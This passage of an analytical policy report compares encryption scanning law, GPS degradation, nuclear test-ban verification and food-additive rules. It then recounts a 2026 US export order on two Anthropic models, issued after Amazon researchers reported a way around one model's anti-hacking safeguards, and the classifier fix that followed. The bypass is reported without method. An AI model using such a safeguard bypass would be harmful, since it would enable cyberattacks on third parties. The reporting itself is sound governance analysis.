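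### American lawsuits in place of scanning orders

American law requires companies to report abuse material they find but does not require them to look for it. The Fourth Amendment restricts searches by the government, and a court might treat a company that is forced to scan as the government's agent. Defendants could then ask judges to exclude the evidence. Congress therefore has a reason not to require scanning, no matter how accurate the tools become.

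The STOP CSAM Act would instead make it easier for victims to sue services that recklessly host child sexual abuse material or help people share it. Critics fear that a court could count the decision to offer end-to-end encryption as evidence of recklessness. A company worried about lawsuits might also scan more than necessary, with whatever tool it has, because it could be sued for missed abuse, while false alarms would mostly harm its users. According to *Congress Could Put Encrypted Messaging at Risk in Next Week's Defense Vote* (Mullin, 2026), Senator Josh Hawley announced in July that the bill was part of the Senate's annual defence bill, and Congress is likely to vote on the final package in the week after 4 December. Mullin writes for the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a campaign group that opposes the bill.

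### Why a perfect scanner would still meet opposition

In *Bugs in Our Pockets* (2021), fourteen security researchers, including Blaze, Diffie, Landau and Rivest, argue that client-side scanning is dangerous regardless of its error rate. It puts a search program on every device and lets someone other than the owner decide what the program looks for. If a government forced a company to add image fingerprints of protest posters, the software would find them just as accurately. Users could not detect the change, because a fingerprint does not reveal the original picture. Criminals or hostile states might also take control of the scanner, exposing people who had never been suspects.

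Levy and Robinson, the British officials who proposed the silent participant, answered in a 2022 paper that engineers could manage these risks. Several child protection groups could compile the list independently, as Apple had planned, so that no single government controlled it. Researchers at Princeton have since designed cryptographic proofs that would let users check that particular groups had approved the whole list. These measures make it much harder to change the list secretly, but they do less to stop a parliament from voting to add terrorist or copyrighted material and ordering the company to use the new list. The strength of the objection therefore depends on the government concerned and on how hard it would be to repeal the limits, neither of which would change even if the scanning software never made a mistake.

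The other objection comes from American cases about drug-sniffing dogs. In *United States v. Place* (1983), the Supreme Court reasoned that a dog's sniff at luggage was not a "search" under the Fourth Amendment, because it revealed only whether the bag contained illegal drugs. In *Illinois v. Caballes* (2005), the Court applied this reasoning to a car that police had lawfully stopped. It reasoned that nobody has a legitimate interest in hiding contraband, so a test that reveals only whether contraband is present does not invade legitimate privacy.

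The legal scholar Bambauer argues that mass searching is easier to justify when a search reveals only crime. If police need no suspicion to have a dog sniff one bag, they need none to have it sniff every bag in the airport. In her *Caballes* dissent, Justice Ruth Bader Ginsburg warned that police could now take dogs along whole rows of parked cars. An accurate message scanner fits this reasoning even better than a dog does, since the argument for exempting anyone weakens as the scanner gets better at ignoring lawful messages.

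Some people would welcome that result, because a machine that checks everyone does not single out the poor or minorities, as officers choosing whom to stop may do, and an innocent person who is never flagged loses little. This argument is strongest for known images, where the offence is serious and the picture itself is usually the evidence. It is much weaker for grooming, because the software has to interpret lawful conversations to determine whether to report them.

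The dog cases also contain two limits. In his dissent in *Caballes*, Justice David Souter called the infallible dog a legal fiction, citing tests in which dogs gave false alerts between 12.5% and 60% of the time. A more accurate tool would answer that objection, but it would not have helped the police in *Florida v. Jardines* (2013), where the Court held that officers had conducted a search by bringing a dog to the front door of a house. The majority reasoned that the officers had entered private property to gather evidence, so the dog's accuracy made no difference.

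## Three cases where the tools improved: GPS, nuclear tests and food additives

Governments never gained a tool that could tell harmful encrypted messages from harmless ones without reading them. The history of encryption therefore shows what they do while detection stays poor, but not what they do once it improves. Satellite navigation, nuclear testing and food safety allow that comparison because their enforcement tools improved greatly. The rules changed in all three fields, but they did not always become narrower.

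### GPS: from a worldwide error to local jamming

The Global Positioning System (GPS) is a set of American military satellites that broadcast the time and their own positions. A receiver measures how long each signal takes to arrive, converts the delay into a distance and combines several distances to find its location. Anyone with a receiver can do this, so an enemy could use the same signals to guide a missile that a fishing boat uses to navigate.

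In the 1990s the Pentagon dealt with this danger by making the civilian signal less accurate, a policy called Selective Availability. As Porteous and Kaplan explain in *GPS and the Limits of Control* (2026), the satellites added small, unpredictable errors to their time signals and broadcast slightly false orbits. A radio signal travels about 300 metres in a millionth of a second, so a clock error of a third of a millionth of a second makes a satellite seem 100 metres nearer or farther than it is. Military receivers could subtract the errors and were accurate to about 16 metres. The position shown by a civilian receiver drifted, usually staying within about 100 metres of the true one. This blanket rule affected every civilian user on Earth, though almost none of them were guiding missiles.

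The United States stopped degrading GPS signals at midnight on 1 May 2000. In his *Statement on the Decision To Stop Degrading Global Positioning System Signals* (2000), Clinton cited threat assessments that expected minimal harm to national security. He added that the United States had shown it could deny GPS signals in a single region. Arthur Money, an assistant secretary of defense, also cited this ability in the White House's *Press Briefing* (2000). He said that if American forces were fighting in the Balkans, they could block the signal there while people in Berlin or Athens noticed nothing.

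Money would not explain the method, which Porteous and Kaplan identify as jamming, or drowning the GPS signal in radio noise. A jammer can't block an enemy's receiver without also blocking a nearby ambulance driver's. Jamming still made a narrower restriction possible because it affects only one area.

The Pentagon's explanation is fairly credible because the government set the condition before it made the decision. In a 1996 directive, the president promised to end Selective Availability by 2006 and ordered work on ways to stop hostile use of GPS. According to Money, the government's policy was to keep the errors until it could counter an adversary's use of the signal. The last convincing test came shortly before the military's joint staff recommended the change in February 2000.

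By then, however, the errors gave much less protection than they once had. The exact position of a receiver at a surveyed point is known, so the receiver can calculate the error in the signal and broadcast a correction to nearby receivers. *A Policy Direction for the Global Positioning System* (Pace, Frost and colleagues, 1995) reported that such corrections improved civilian accuracy from about 100 metres to 5 to 10 metres or less. In 1995 the Federal Aviation Administration awarded a $475 million contract for a nationwide system to remove errors that another part of the government was adding.

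The National Research Council's *The Global Positioning System* (1995) concluded that Selective Availability would soon be essentially useless against precision attacks and recommended jamming instead. But military receivers usually had to find the civilian signal before they could lock on to the encrypted one, so jamming aimed at the enemy could leave American troops without GPS too. The council thought the forces could learn to operate under jamming in less than three years, and it urged the Pentagon to buy receivers that could find the encrypted signal directly.

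Correction systems were reducing the value of Selective Availability, but that does not explain why the restriction ended in 2000. The Pentagon kept the errors in the signal for five years after the council's report. It had told the council that an enemy was more likely to exploit the plain civilian signal than the corrections, in which case the restriction still had some value against less sophisticated opponents. If the restriction had nonetheless become useless, the Pentagon gave up little by dropping it, and jamming may have mattered less than Money suggested.

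Companies also wanted the errors removed. A consultants' forecast for the council put sales of GPS equipment and systems from 1994 to 2004 at $42 billion with the errors and $64 billion without them. The errors also affected the Pentagon's own forces, which had come to rely on civilian receivers. In the 1991 Gulf War the army had so few military receivers that troops taped commercial ones to their vehicles, and the Pentagon switched the errors off until the war ended. By 1994, with the errors back on, the armed forces were using tens of thousands of civilian receivers.

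Porteous and Kaplan add a budgetary motive. In a 1997 agreement, the Department of Transportation was to pay for a second civilian signal while the Pentagon looked into a new signal reserved for the military. Defence budgets were flat or falling, and a popular civilian programme helped to justify the expense. This may explain why the Pentagon cooperated, but it doesn't explain the date, because the first satellite carrying the new military signal did not launch until 2005.

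Aviation Today's *The Real Reason Selective Availability Was Turned Off* (2000) collected other theories about the timing. Many observers had expected the errors to last until 2003 or 2004. Some suspected that the White House ended them early to discourage Europe from building its own satellite system (Galileo), to strengthen the US position at a conference on radio frequencies that began a week later, or to help Al Gore's presidential campaign. Money denied that the conference was the motive, though he agreed the change would be welcome there.

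Most likely, commercial demand and the correction systems persuaded the government to end the restriction eventually, and jamming let it do so six years before the deadline. The restriction has not returned, and in 2007 the government decided to buy its next generation of satellites without the feature, according to its page on *Selective Availability*.

### Why the 1963 test ban left out underground explosions

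A nuclear explosion in the atmosphere scatters radioactive debris that other countries can collect and analyse. An explosion deep underground traps most of its debris, so the main evidence is ground shaking similar to a small earthquake.

Seismologists distinguish explosions from earthquakes by the kinds of waves they produce. An explosion pushes rock outwards in every direction and sends out strong compression waves. In most earthquakes, two blocks of rock slide past each other, which produces more sideways motion and stronger waves along the Earth's surface. An event with strong compression waves and weak surface waves therefore suggests an explosion. Depth also helps, because an event 50 kilometres down is too deep to be a bomb. These methods work less well on small events, whose surface waves may disappear in the background noise.

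In 1958 experts from East and West met in Geneva and designed a worldwide network of seismic stations backed by on-site inspections. *The Partial Test-Ban Treaty* (Waldegrave, 1988), a British minister's account, describes how confidence in the design then fell. New data suggested that explosions were harder to distinguish from earthquakes than the experts had thought. In 1959 a study by Albert Latter showed that a country could muffle a bomb by setting it off in a large underground cavity.

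In February 1960 the Western governments proposed to ban only the tests that the network could verify. The ban would cover tests in the atmosphere and under water, tests in space as high as instruments could detect them, and underground tests above seismic magnitude 4.75. A joint research programme would try to lower that limit. The proposal tied the scope of the rule to detection, as the claim does, but better instruments would have made the ban broader rather than narrower.

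The Soviet Union accepted the idea on condition that everyone also stopped smaller tests while the research went on. The two sides were moving closer to agreement when the Soviets shot down an American U-2 spy plane that May. The summit where they might have reached a deal then collapsed.

The dispute eventually came down to how many inspections each side would accept. According to the IAEA, the United Nations' nuclear agency, the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, indicated in December 1962 that he might accept two or three a year. The Americans wanted more. By July 1963 Khrushchev would accept none. He feared that inspectors would spy, the danger of intrusive monitoring that Vaynman and Volpe describe. Negotiators then needed less than two weeks to agree on a treaty banning tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water. Poor detection explains why the Americans insisted on inspections,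 but not why the two governments failed to agree on a number after coming within a few visits a year of each other.

### How the 1974 limit came to be 150 kilotons

Seismology had improved much by 1974. That year, *Memorandum From Jan Lodal of the National Security Council Staff* reported to Secretary of State Henry Kissinger that distant stations could identify all but about 2% of seismic events equivalent to more than 5 kilotons. (A kiloton is the energy of 1,000 tons of TNT, and the Hiroshima bomb released about 15.) Muffling might in theory hide a test of up to 50 kilotons, though larger tests were more likely to be detected by other means.

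The treaty that President Nixon and the Soviet leader Leonid Brezhnev signed that July banned only underground weapons tests above 150 kilotons, a much higher limit than the instruments required. The two countries' military programmes explain the number better. The Department of Defense and Atomic Energy Commission, in *DoD and AEC Position on Threshold Test Ban* (1974), asked for a limit that would let the United States modernize its nuclear forces. Kissinger (1974), in *National Security Decision Memorandum 256*, set a minimum of 100 kilotons for the limit and told officials to plan to finish all essential tests above that level before the ban began in 1976.

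*On the "Threshold" Test Ban Treaties of 1974–76* (Timerbaev, 2007) recounts a story from a former deputy of Kissinger's. According to the deputy, the American military wanted a threshold of 600 kilotons. Kissinger thought this too high and agreed on 200 with the Soviet foreign minister, and Nixon then asked for 150 at the summit. The story is second-hand, but Timerbaev, who negotiated for the Soviet side, thought it fairly reliable. He adds that both countries had largely finished developing their biggest warheads. Lodal had advised that a threshold treaty would be "essentially a cosmetic agreement".

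Under a limit on size, unlike a complete ban, seismologists must estimate how big an explosion was as well as recognise it. In a commonly used formula, magnitude rises by about 0.75 when the yield increases tenfold. An error of 0.3 in magnitude therefore changes the estimated yield by a factor of 2.5, so a lawful test of 150 kilotons could look like one of nearly 380.

That uncertainty led to years of dispute over Soviet compliance. In *The Threshold Test Ban Treaty*, Ifft recalls that American officials leaked charges of Soviet cheating to newspapers, and that scientists could not refute the charges because the same data fitted yields above and below the limit. The Soviet test site had harder rock than the American one, so an explosion of the same size produced a stronger seismic signal there. British seismologists allowed for this better than the Americans did, and experts eventually accepted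 their lower yield estimates.

The two countries solved the problem in 1988 by letting each other's scientists measure a test on site. The visitors ran a cable down a hole near the bomb and recorded how fast the shock wave crushed the cable, which gave a direct estimate of the yield. The treaty entered into force in December 1990 with its original limit, which the new method had made enforceable.

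No instrument could distinguish weapons tests from the "peaceful" explosions that the Soviets used to dig canals and put out burning oil wells, because the devices were essentially the same. The negotiators therefore classified explosions by location. Those inside a declared test site counted as weapons tests, while those elsewhere counted as peaceful and came under a separate treaty with the same 150-kiloton limit on individual explosions.

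### From a partial ban to a complete one

von Hippel, Feiveson and Paine (1987), in *A Low-Threshold Nuclear Test Ban*, give reason to doubt that detection had ever been the whole dispute. By then experts agreed that 25 to 30 stations inside each country could identify even muffled tests down to a few kilotons. Opponents of a full ban, who had argued for more than two decades mainly that nobody could verify it, now stressed that the United States needed tests to develop new weapons and check old ones. Von Hippel and his colleagues favoured tighter limits, so they had an interest in making their opponents look inconsistent, but the Reagan administration said openly that it would need tests for as long as it relied on nuclear weapons.

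Better monitoring did persuade some politicians. In 1986 the House of Representatives voted to withhold money for American tests above one kiloton if the Soviets observed the same limit and accepted seismic stations on their territory. The provision tied the limit to what instruments could verify, but it was dropped in negotiations with the Senate.

The complete ban came after the Cold War. The Soviet Union stopped testing in 1990, and the United States followed in 1992. In 1996 governments concluded the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, which forbids all nuclear explosions, including peaceful ones.

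| Treaty | What it bans | What monitors could identify | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1963 | Tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water | Underground, roughly magnitude 4.75 and above | In force |
| 1974 | Underground weapons tests above 150 kilotons | Nearly all events above 5 kilotons, unless muffled | In force since 1990 |
| 1996 | All nuclear explosions | Today, about 0.5 kilotons and above | Not in force |

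The treaty's monitoring system detects vibrations in the ground, oceans and air, and samples the air for radioactive particles and gases. The CTBTO (2026), which runs the system, reports that 307 of a planned 337 facilities are working. They can identify a test with an explosive yield of about 500 tonnes of TNT, a thirtieth of the Hiroshima bomb's. This sensitivity makes it much harder to develop new weapons in secret, and it gave governments a practical way to enforce a ban that they could have declared in 1958 but not enforced.

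The treaty still has no binding force because nine of the 44 countries that must ratify it have not done so. *UN spotlights nuclear weapon states' refusal to ratify test ban treaty* (Lederer, 2026) lists the United States, Russia and China among the holdouts. When the US Senate rejected the treaty in 1999, opponents cited undetectable small tests and the need to keep the arsenal reliable.

A dispute this year shows how the missing ratifications limit verification. The United States accused China of a secret test on 22 June 2020 near its old test site at Lop Nur. According to OPB's *U.S. releases new details on alleged secret Chinese nuclear test* (2026), an American official said that the Chinese had muffled the explosion, while an outside expert estimated that an unmuffled blast of that magnitude would equal perhaps tens of tons of TNT. The monitoring system recorded two tiny events 12 seconds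 apart, far below its 500-tonne limit, and the CTBTO could not say what caused them. Inspectors could look for evidence on the ground, but the treaty doesn't allow this until it is in force. President Trump has meanwhile threatened to resume American tests "on an equal basis", as Daryl Kimball notes in the Arms Control Association's *The CTBT at 30* (2026).

Seismologists improved mainly at detecting weak signals and telling explosions from earthquakes, but they never learned to tell harmful nuclear explosions from useful ones. Detection of this kind helps governments enforce a broad ban, and they broadened the ban on nuclear tests as seismology improved.

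### The Delaney Clause and ever smaller traces

Food law reached a similar result in a different way. In 1958 Congress required manufacturers to show that a food additive was safe before they sold it. James Delaney, a representative from New York, secured a clause that no additive could be considered safe if it caused cancer in people or animals. The clause applied at any dose, whatever the additive's benefits. Congress added a similar clause for colourings in 1960.

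A flat rule made sense at the time. Scientists could not identify a safe dose of a carcinogen, and they knew of few substances that caused cancer in animals, so the ban ruled out few additives. It also spared the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) from arguing with each manufacturer about how much cancer risk was acceptable.

Chemists in the 1950s could typically measure traces down to about one part per million, or one milligram in a kilogram of food. By the 1980s they could often measure parts per billion, and for some substances parts per trillion, a millionth of the old limit. They found small amounts of carcinogens in food that had seemed free of them. Meanwhile, researchers were identifying more carcinogens through animal tests. As a result, the clause applied much more widely, although its wording had not changed.

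The hormone diethylstilbestrol (DES), which farmers used to fatten cattle, shows how this could happen. In 1962 Congress allowed carcinogenic drugs in livestock if an approved test found no residue in the meat. DES passed when the test could not detect residues below about two parts per billion. In the early 1970s researchers gave cattle a radioactive version of the drug and found smaller traces in their livers. The FDA tried to withdraw approval of DES, lost in court in 1974 because it had held no hearing, and banned the drug in 1979. In later rules it defined "no residue" as an amount that would cause less than a one-in-a-million lifetime risk of cancer, so that more sensitive instruments would no longer change what the law allowed.

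Congress could also make an exception when enough people wanted one. In 1977 the FDA proposed to ban the sweetener saccharin because it had caused bladder tumours in rats. Saccharin was then the only artificial sweetener on the American market, and the proposal caused a public outcry. Congress suspended the ban and required a warning label instead, although no tool had yet shown that saccharin was harmless.

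### The attempt at a negligible-risk exception

Regulators had a tool, quantitative risk assessment, that seemed to separate dangerous traces from trivial ones. Researchers give animals large doses of a substance, count the tumours and extrapolate down to the small amounts that people consume. A lifetime risk of one in a million means that at most about 250 of the 250 million Americans alive in 1990 would develop cancer from the substance over their lifetimes, or three or four a year. The calculation usually assumes that risk falls in proportion to dose, which nobody can check directly at such low levels. Critics also pointed out that people consume many such substances at once.

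The FDA used these assessments to try to allow two dyes, Orange No. 17 and Red No. 19, in cosmetics. It estimated the lifetime risk at one in 19 billion for the orange dye and one in 9 million for the red. In *Public Citizen v. Young* (1987), a federal appeals court accepted that these risks were tiny but ruled that the law on colourings allowed no exception for them.

Pesticide residues faced different rules in raw and processed food. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) could weigh benefits against risks in setting limits for raw crops. But if drying or pressing a crop concentrated the residue above the raw limit, the residue legally became a food additive and the Delaney Clause applied, so the same fungicide could be legal on grapes and illegal in raisins. The clause could also keep out a new pesticide with a slight cancer risk while an older one that was more dangerous in other ways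 stayed in use. In 1987 a National Academy of Sciences panel recommended a single negligible-risk standard for raw and processed food. The next year the EPA announced that it would allow carcinogenic residues if the lifetime risk was no more than about one in a million.

Kathleen Les, a Californian, challenged the EPA's policy together with the state of California, environmental and consumer groups and a trade union federation. Their case concerned four pesticides, benomyl, mancozeb, phosmet and trifluralin, in foods such as raisins, tomato products and mint oil. In *Les v. Reilly* (1992), a federal appeals court ruled against the EPA. The judges held that the clause clearly banned carcinogenic additives whatever the degree of risk, and that only Congress could change it. They therefore did not need to decide whether the EPA's risk estimates were right.

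The ruling made a change in the law more urgent. In a 1995 settlement the EPA agreed to apply the clause to dozens of pesticides, which farmers and manufacturers then faced losing. Environmental groups wanted better protection for children, because the existing limits had largely ignored children's diets and development. The Food Quality Protection Act of 1996 gave each side part of what it wanted and passed the House 417 to 0. It removed pesticide residues from the Delaney Clause and required "a reasonable certainty" of no harm from all exposures combined, with an extra tenfold margin for children unless reliable data showed that a smaller margin was safe. The new standard allowed trivial residues in processed food, but it also covered raw crops, where it was often stricter than the old one.

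The 1996 law left the clause unchanged for other additives and for colourings. In 2018 the FDA withdrew approval for six synthetic flavourings after advocacy groups petitioned it, although it considered them safe at the levels in food. In January 2025 it withdrew approval for Red No. 3, a dye common in sweets, because high doses cause thyroid tumours in male rats. According to the FDA, the hormonal process that causes these tumours does not occur in humans. The agency gave food manufacturers until 15 January 2027 to stop using the dye, and makers of swallowed medicines another year.

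### What separates the cases

Seismometers and chemical tests improved mainly by detecting smaller explosions and smaller residues, without showing that any of them were harmless. Governments could therefore enforce a wider test ban, and the Delaney Clause became stricter without anyone amending it.

Risk assessment, by contrast, was meant to distinguish what was harmful from what was not, and regulators did use it to write narrower rules. That does support the claim. But the method was available for both pesticides and dyes, and only pesticides were exempted from the clause. The difference came from politics and the wording of the statutes. Farmers, manufacturers and campaigners all had something to gain from a new pesticide law. Fewer people depended on any one dye, and manufacturers could usually switch to another.

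Jamming narrowed the GPS restriction without sorting users. It let the military act in one place, which was enough because the danger came from an enemy in a war zone. Acting in one place would not have helped the FDA, because the additives it regulated were in food across the country.

The cases also differ in who had to agree. The president could end Selective Availability on the Pentagon's advice, and did so less than three months after the joint staff's report. The EPA's negligible-risk policy needed an act of Congress, which came eight years later. The test ban still needs nine more governments to ratify it, regardless of how well seismometers work.

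## The June 2026 export order on Anthropic's models

In June 2026, the US government restricted two of Anthropic's AI models without needing anyone else's agreement. The Commerce Department sent the company a private letter that took effect immediately, and withdrew the restriction in another letter 18 days later. Officials aimed the restriction at foreigners, but Anthropic could not tell which of its users were foreign, so it cut off everyone.

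Anthropic had released the two models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, on 9 June. They share an underlying model, which is unusually good at finding and exploiting flaws in software. Fable 5 was for the general public and had safeguards to block dangerous requests. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and Anthropic offered it only to a small group of trusted organisations for defensive security work.

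### From foreign nationals to everyone

In a letter that arrived at 5:21 p.m. on Friday 12 June, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick told Anthropic that it needed a licence before giving any foreign national access to either model, anywhere in the world. He threatened criminal and civil penalties, according to News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). The restriction also applied to foreigners inside the United States, including Anthropic employees, but not to permanent residents. The letter came after Amazon researchers reported a way around Fable 5's safeguards against misuse for hacking.

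Anthropic switched off both models for all customers within hours. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), the company objected to recalling a product "deployed to hundreds of millions of people" over a minor flaw. It later explained in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that the order had applied immediately and that the company had "no reliable way to verify nationality in real-time". Blocking users in other countries would not have been enough, because an internet address may suggest a user's location but not their nationality.

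Even a good nationality check would have left Anthropic at risk of violating the order. If a service had 100 million users in the United States, 5 million of them foreign nationals covered by the order, a check that caught 99% of those foreign nationals would still let 50,000 through, each a possible violation. If it also wrongly flagged 1% of the other users, it would lock out 950,000 people who were allowed to use the service. A company that faces criminal penalties for letting covered users in, but only lost sales for locking permitted users out, has a strong reason to block everyone.

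This is good evidence that a missing detection tool can widen a restriction, but the order was already broad before Anthropic tried to apply it. According to the Miami Herald's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026), Lutnick wrote that he feared military intelligence services in China, Russia or other countries of concern might use the models. Nationality was a poor proxy for that danger. A passport check would have let Americans back in, but it would still have excluded a Canadian hospital's security team and would not have stopped a spy who used an American's account.

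The total shutdown was also partly Anthropic's choice. Reddie (2026), in *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain*, notes that it may have served a political purpose. It put far more pressure on the government than slowly restoring access for verified American customers would have.

### How access returned

Anthropic's staff and government officials talked almost every day. More than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts signed an open letter asking the government to lift the restrictions, because many defenders had lost a tool they used. The table shows who could use each model as the talks went on, including GPT-5.6, a rival model that OpenAI released in the same weeks.

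| Date | Mythos 5 | Fable 5 | GPT-5.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 June | Small group of trusted organisations | General public | Not released |
| 12 June | No customers | No customers | Not released |
| 26 June | Government agrees to named organisations | No customers | About 20 approved organisations |
| 1 July | Set of US organisations, with more under discussion | General public | Approved organisations |
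| 8 July | As before | General public | Government clears a broad release |

In his letter of 26 June, Lutnick dropped the Mythos 5 licence requirement for organisations listed in an annex, their foreign employees and Anthropic's own foreign employees. He kept the restrictions on Fable 5 and reserved the right to change the list "at any time", according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026).

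The model with fewer safeguards therefore became available again first. Anthropic knew who its Mythos customers were, so the government could approve them by name. It had similarly made exceptions for banks when it limited encryption exports in the 1990s. The exemption also covered foreign employees, so the approved organisations did not have to sort their staff by nationality.

On 30 June Lutnick withdrew the controls on both models. In return, Anthropic had agreed to look for and address security risks, work with the government on protocols for these and future models, and report malicious activity (Thomas, Freifeld and Seetharaman, 2026, *US lifts curbs on Anthropic's Fable, Mythos AI models*). Lutnick said he could reimpose the licence requirement if circumstances changed or the company broke its commitments. Fable 5 returned on 1 July, 19 days after the shutdown. Anthropic no longer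 needed a licence to supply Mythos 5, but it was still coordinating with the government over which other organisations could have it.

The lack of a check on users' nationality had turned a restriction on foreigners into a general shutdown, but neither Lutnick's terms for ending it nor Anthropic's own list of commitments included such a check. The law firm Greenberg Traurig's client guide, *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026), had advised AI companies to consider whether they needed nationality controls.

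### What changed in 19 days

Anthropic did improve a different tool, the classifiers that Fable 5 partly relies on to check requests and answers and block those that look dangerous. The company trained a new classifier that it says stops the technique in Amazon's report more than 99% of the time. The new classifier also blocks harmless requests more often during ordinary programming, and Fable 5 passes blocked requests to an older model. Government researchers tested the old and new safeguards and, Anthropic says, agreed that both were extraordinarily strong.

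These classifiers are meant to separate dangerous requests from harmless ones, whoever sends them. If they work well enough, the company has less need to know a user's nationality. The restriction then applies to certain requests rather than certain people, which fits the claim that better detection makes rules narrower. Monitoring is still broad, however, because the classifiers check everyone's requests and Anthropic keeps Fable 5 customers' data for 30 days to help it investigate misuse.

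The new classifier may not have removed much danger. Anthropic reported that several weaker models, including the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could find the same vulnerabilities, and a company source told Thomas and colleagues that engineers had already fixed them. Anthropic had an interest in making the flaw look small. If Anthropic was right, officials may have relented because they learned the original danger was minor, rather than because the classifier greatly reduced it.

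Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* (2026) quotes a post in which Lutnick attributed the withdrawal to an evaluation of the risks "now presented" by the models. This wording could mean either that the models had become safer or that the government had learned more about them. But if the classifier had been enough, he would not have needed promises about future models. Most plausibly, the classifier gave both sides a reason to settle, and the government used the settlement to gain more influence over later releases. The classifier cannot explain the earlier return of Mythos 5, which depended on approving customers.

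The two sides also had no agreed way to judge how serious the flaw was, and officials had no common standard for deciding which failures justified withdrawing a model. American and British government testers, private organisations and Anthropic's staff had spent thousands of hours trying to defeat Fable 5's safeguards before its release. None had found a method that worked across a wide range of hacking tasks, but Anthropic had warned that narrower failures were likely.

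Anthropic has since proposed a scale for rating the severity of flaws, which it is drafting with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. The scale would score each flaw on how much it adds to what existing tools can do, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easily someone could turn it into an attack, and how easily others could find it. A government using the scale might order a repair for a minor flaw and a shutdown only for a severe one. The companies drafting it also sell AI, so they may prefer a standard that makes shutdowns rare.

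### Whether using a model is an export

Lutnick used an "is informed" letter, in which the Commerce Department privately tells one company that it needs a licence for certain transactions. The department had often used such letters to block sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to China. According to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), the letter to Anthropic relied on a 2018 law that allows temporary controls on emerging technologies essential to national security, and on a regulation that lets the department require a licence when an item might reach foreign military intelligence.

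Export law also covers "deemed exports". If a company releases controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States, the law treats the release as an export to that person's home country. This is how an export rule could apply to a foreign engineer working in California.

The main objection is that using a model does not release the technology. A user sends a question over the internet and receives an answer, while the model's weights (the numbers that make it work) stay on the company's servers. In three advisory opinions between 2009 and 2014, the department said that remote access to software was not an export if it transferred no technology or source code. In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed a bill to extend export controls to remote access, which suggests its members thought the existing law did not cover it.

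The government has two possible replies. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* considers the first, that a foreign company could ask a model huge numbers of questions and train its own model on the answers, a process known as distillation. But the deemed-export rule excludes programs in machine-readable form, even though engineers can sometimes work backwards from these to the source code. It would be odd to treat the possibility of copying as a release for model answers but not for machine-readable programs.

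The second reply is that some answers are controlled technology, such as the instructions needed to build a cyberweapon. Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, finds this arguable. The argument would support a rule against dangerous answers, but Lutnick's order covered both models in full. To justify an order that broad, Rozenshtein writes, the department would have to show that Anthropic's safeguards were inadequate, which was the fact in dispute.

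Critics also objected to the order's geographic reach and to the way the department made it. The military-intelligence regulation names particular countries, but the order covered foreigners from every country. Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the department's export-control bureau, told a House committee in July that other agencies had not formally reviewed the letter and that the law did not require a formal review (S&P Global, 2026). Legion LegalTech, a customer with employees in Canada, challenged the order in court on 23 June, a week before the department withdrew it.

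The order may also be broad because export law sorts people by nationality. Officials who want to act quickly under it will tend to write rules about foreigners, even when another distinction would fit the danger better. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* (2026) adds that, without wider AI safety rules, the department may have had no option except a private order to one company. Mayer Brown suggests the department could instead publish a control specifying which technical features make a model a concern. That would be narrower and easier to predict, but officials would first have to decide what to measure.

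### Was the order a punishment?

The administration and Anthropic were already in conflict. Earlier in the year, the company had refused to let the military use its models for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. The Pentagon then labelled Anthropic a "supply-chain risk", which barred contractors from using its AI in military work. After the export order, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth said events kept proving the Pentagon right to cut the company off. Rozenshtein writes that the government reportedly did not plan to restrict other models with similar hacking abilities.

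The administration gave a different account. David Sacks, a former White House AI adviser, said officials had asked Anthropic to fix the flaw or withdraw Fable 5 and acted only after the company refused. Anthropic said it had received only verbal evidence of a narrow problem. The two accounts are partly compatible, since a company that considered a flaw trivial might well refuse to withdraw its main product.

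Judging between these explanations is hard because the government did not publish the order or the evidence behind it. The letter reporters obtained named the foreign users Lutnick feared but not the hacking capability that would help them. In the *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls* (2026) from Rep. Sam Liccardo's office, two Democrats and two Republicans asked whether other models had the same capability and whether the department had tested them all to the same standard. The answers could show whether the department had singled out Anthropic. Kessler later said the order rested on the government's own evaluation of the risks, but outsiders cannot check this without the results.

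Hostility alone does not explain the events well. The order followed a specific security report, and the department withdrew it while Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon continued. Two weeks after the order, officials also asked OpenAI to hold back a model. But hostility could have made officials quicker to compel Anthropic, or less willing to believe its assurances.

### OpenAI's limited release

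On 26 June, the day Lutnick approved the first Mythos customers, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to a small group instead of the public. OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) says the company had shown officials the model before launch and was limiting access at their request. *GPT-5.6 Lands in Limbo* reports that about 20 government-approved organisations received it first. TechSpot's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 gets staggered release after Trump administration cites national security concerns* (2026) reports that the administration would approve customers case by case, but that its criteria were unclear.

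OpenAI called the arrangement voluntary but said it should not become the long-term default, because it kept the model from ordinary users and from people defending computer systems. On 8 July the administration cleared a broad release.

The government treated OpenAI and Anthropic differently in ways that make the effect of politics hard to isolate. OpenAI received a request before launch, while Anthropic received an order after its product was in use. Anthropic had also let the government test Fable 5 before release, and a person close to the company said officials had approved it. Cooperation before launch may have helped OpenAI, but it did not protect Anthropic from the order.

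Approving customers by name avoids checking millions of identities, but it still restricts access very broadly. The government identified about 20 organisations it trusted with GPT-5.6, and everyone else had to wait, whether or not they posed any danger. OpenAI is working on finer controls, including access based on the risk of a particular customer or task, but it acknowledges that defensive and offensive security work "can initially look similar".

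### The voluntary framework and its secret test

Ten days before the order to Anthropic, President Trump signed an executive order on AI and cybersecurity, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026). It gave agencies 60 days to develop a classified test of models' hacking abilities and a voluntary framework for sharing the most capable models with the government. The NSA director decides which models count as "covered frontier models" after consulting other officials.

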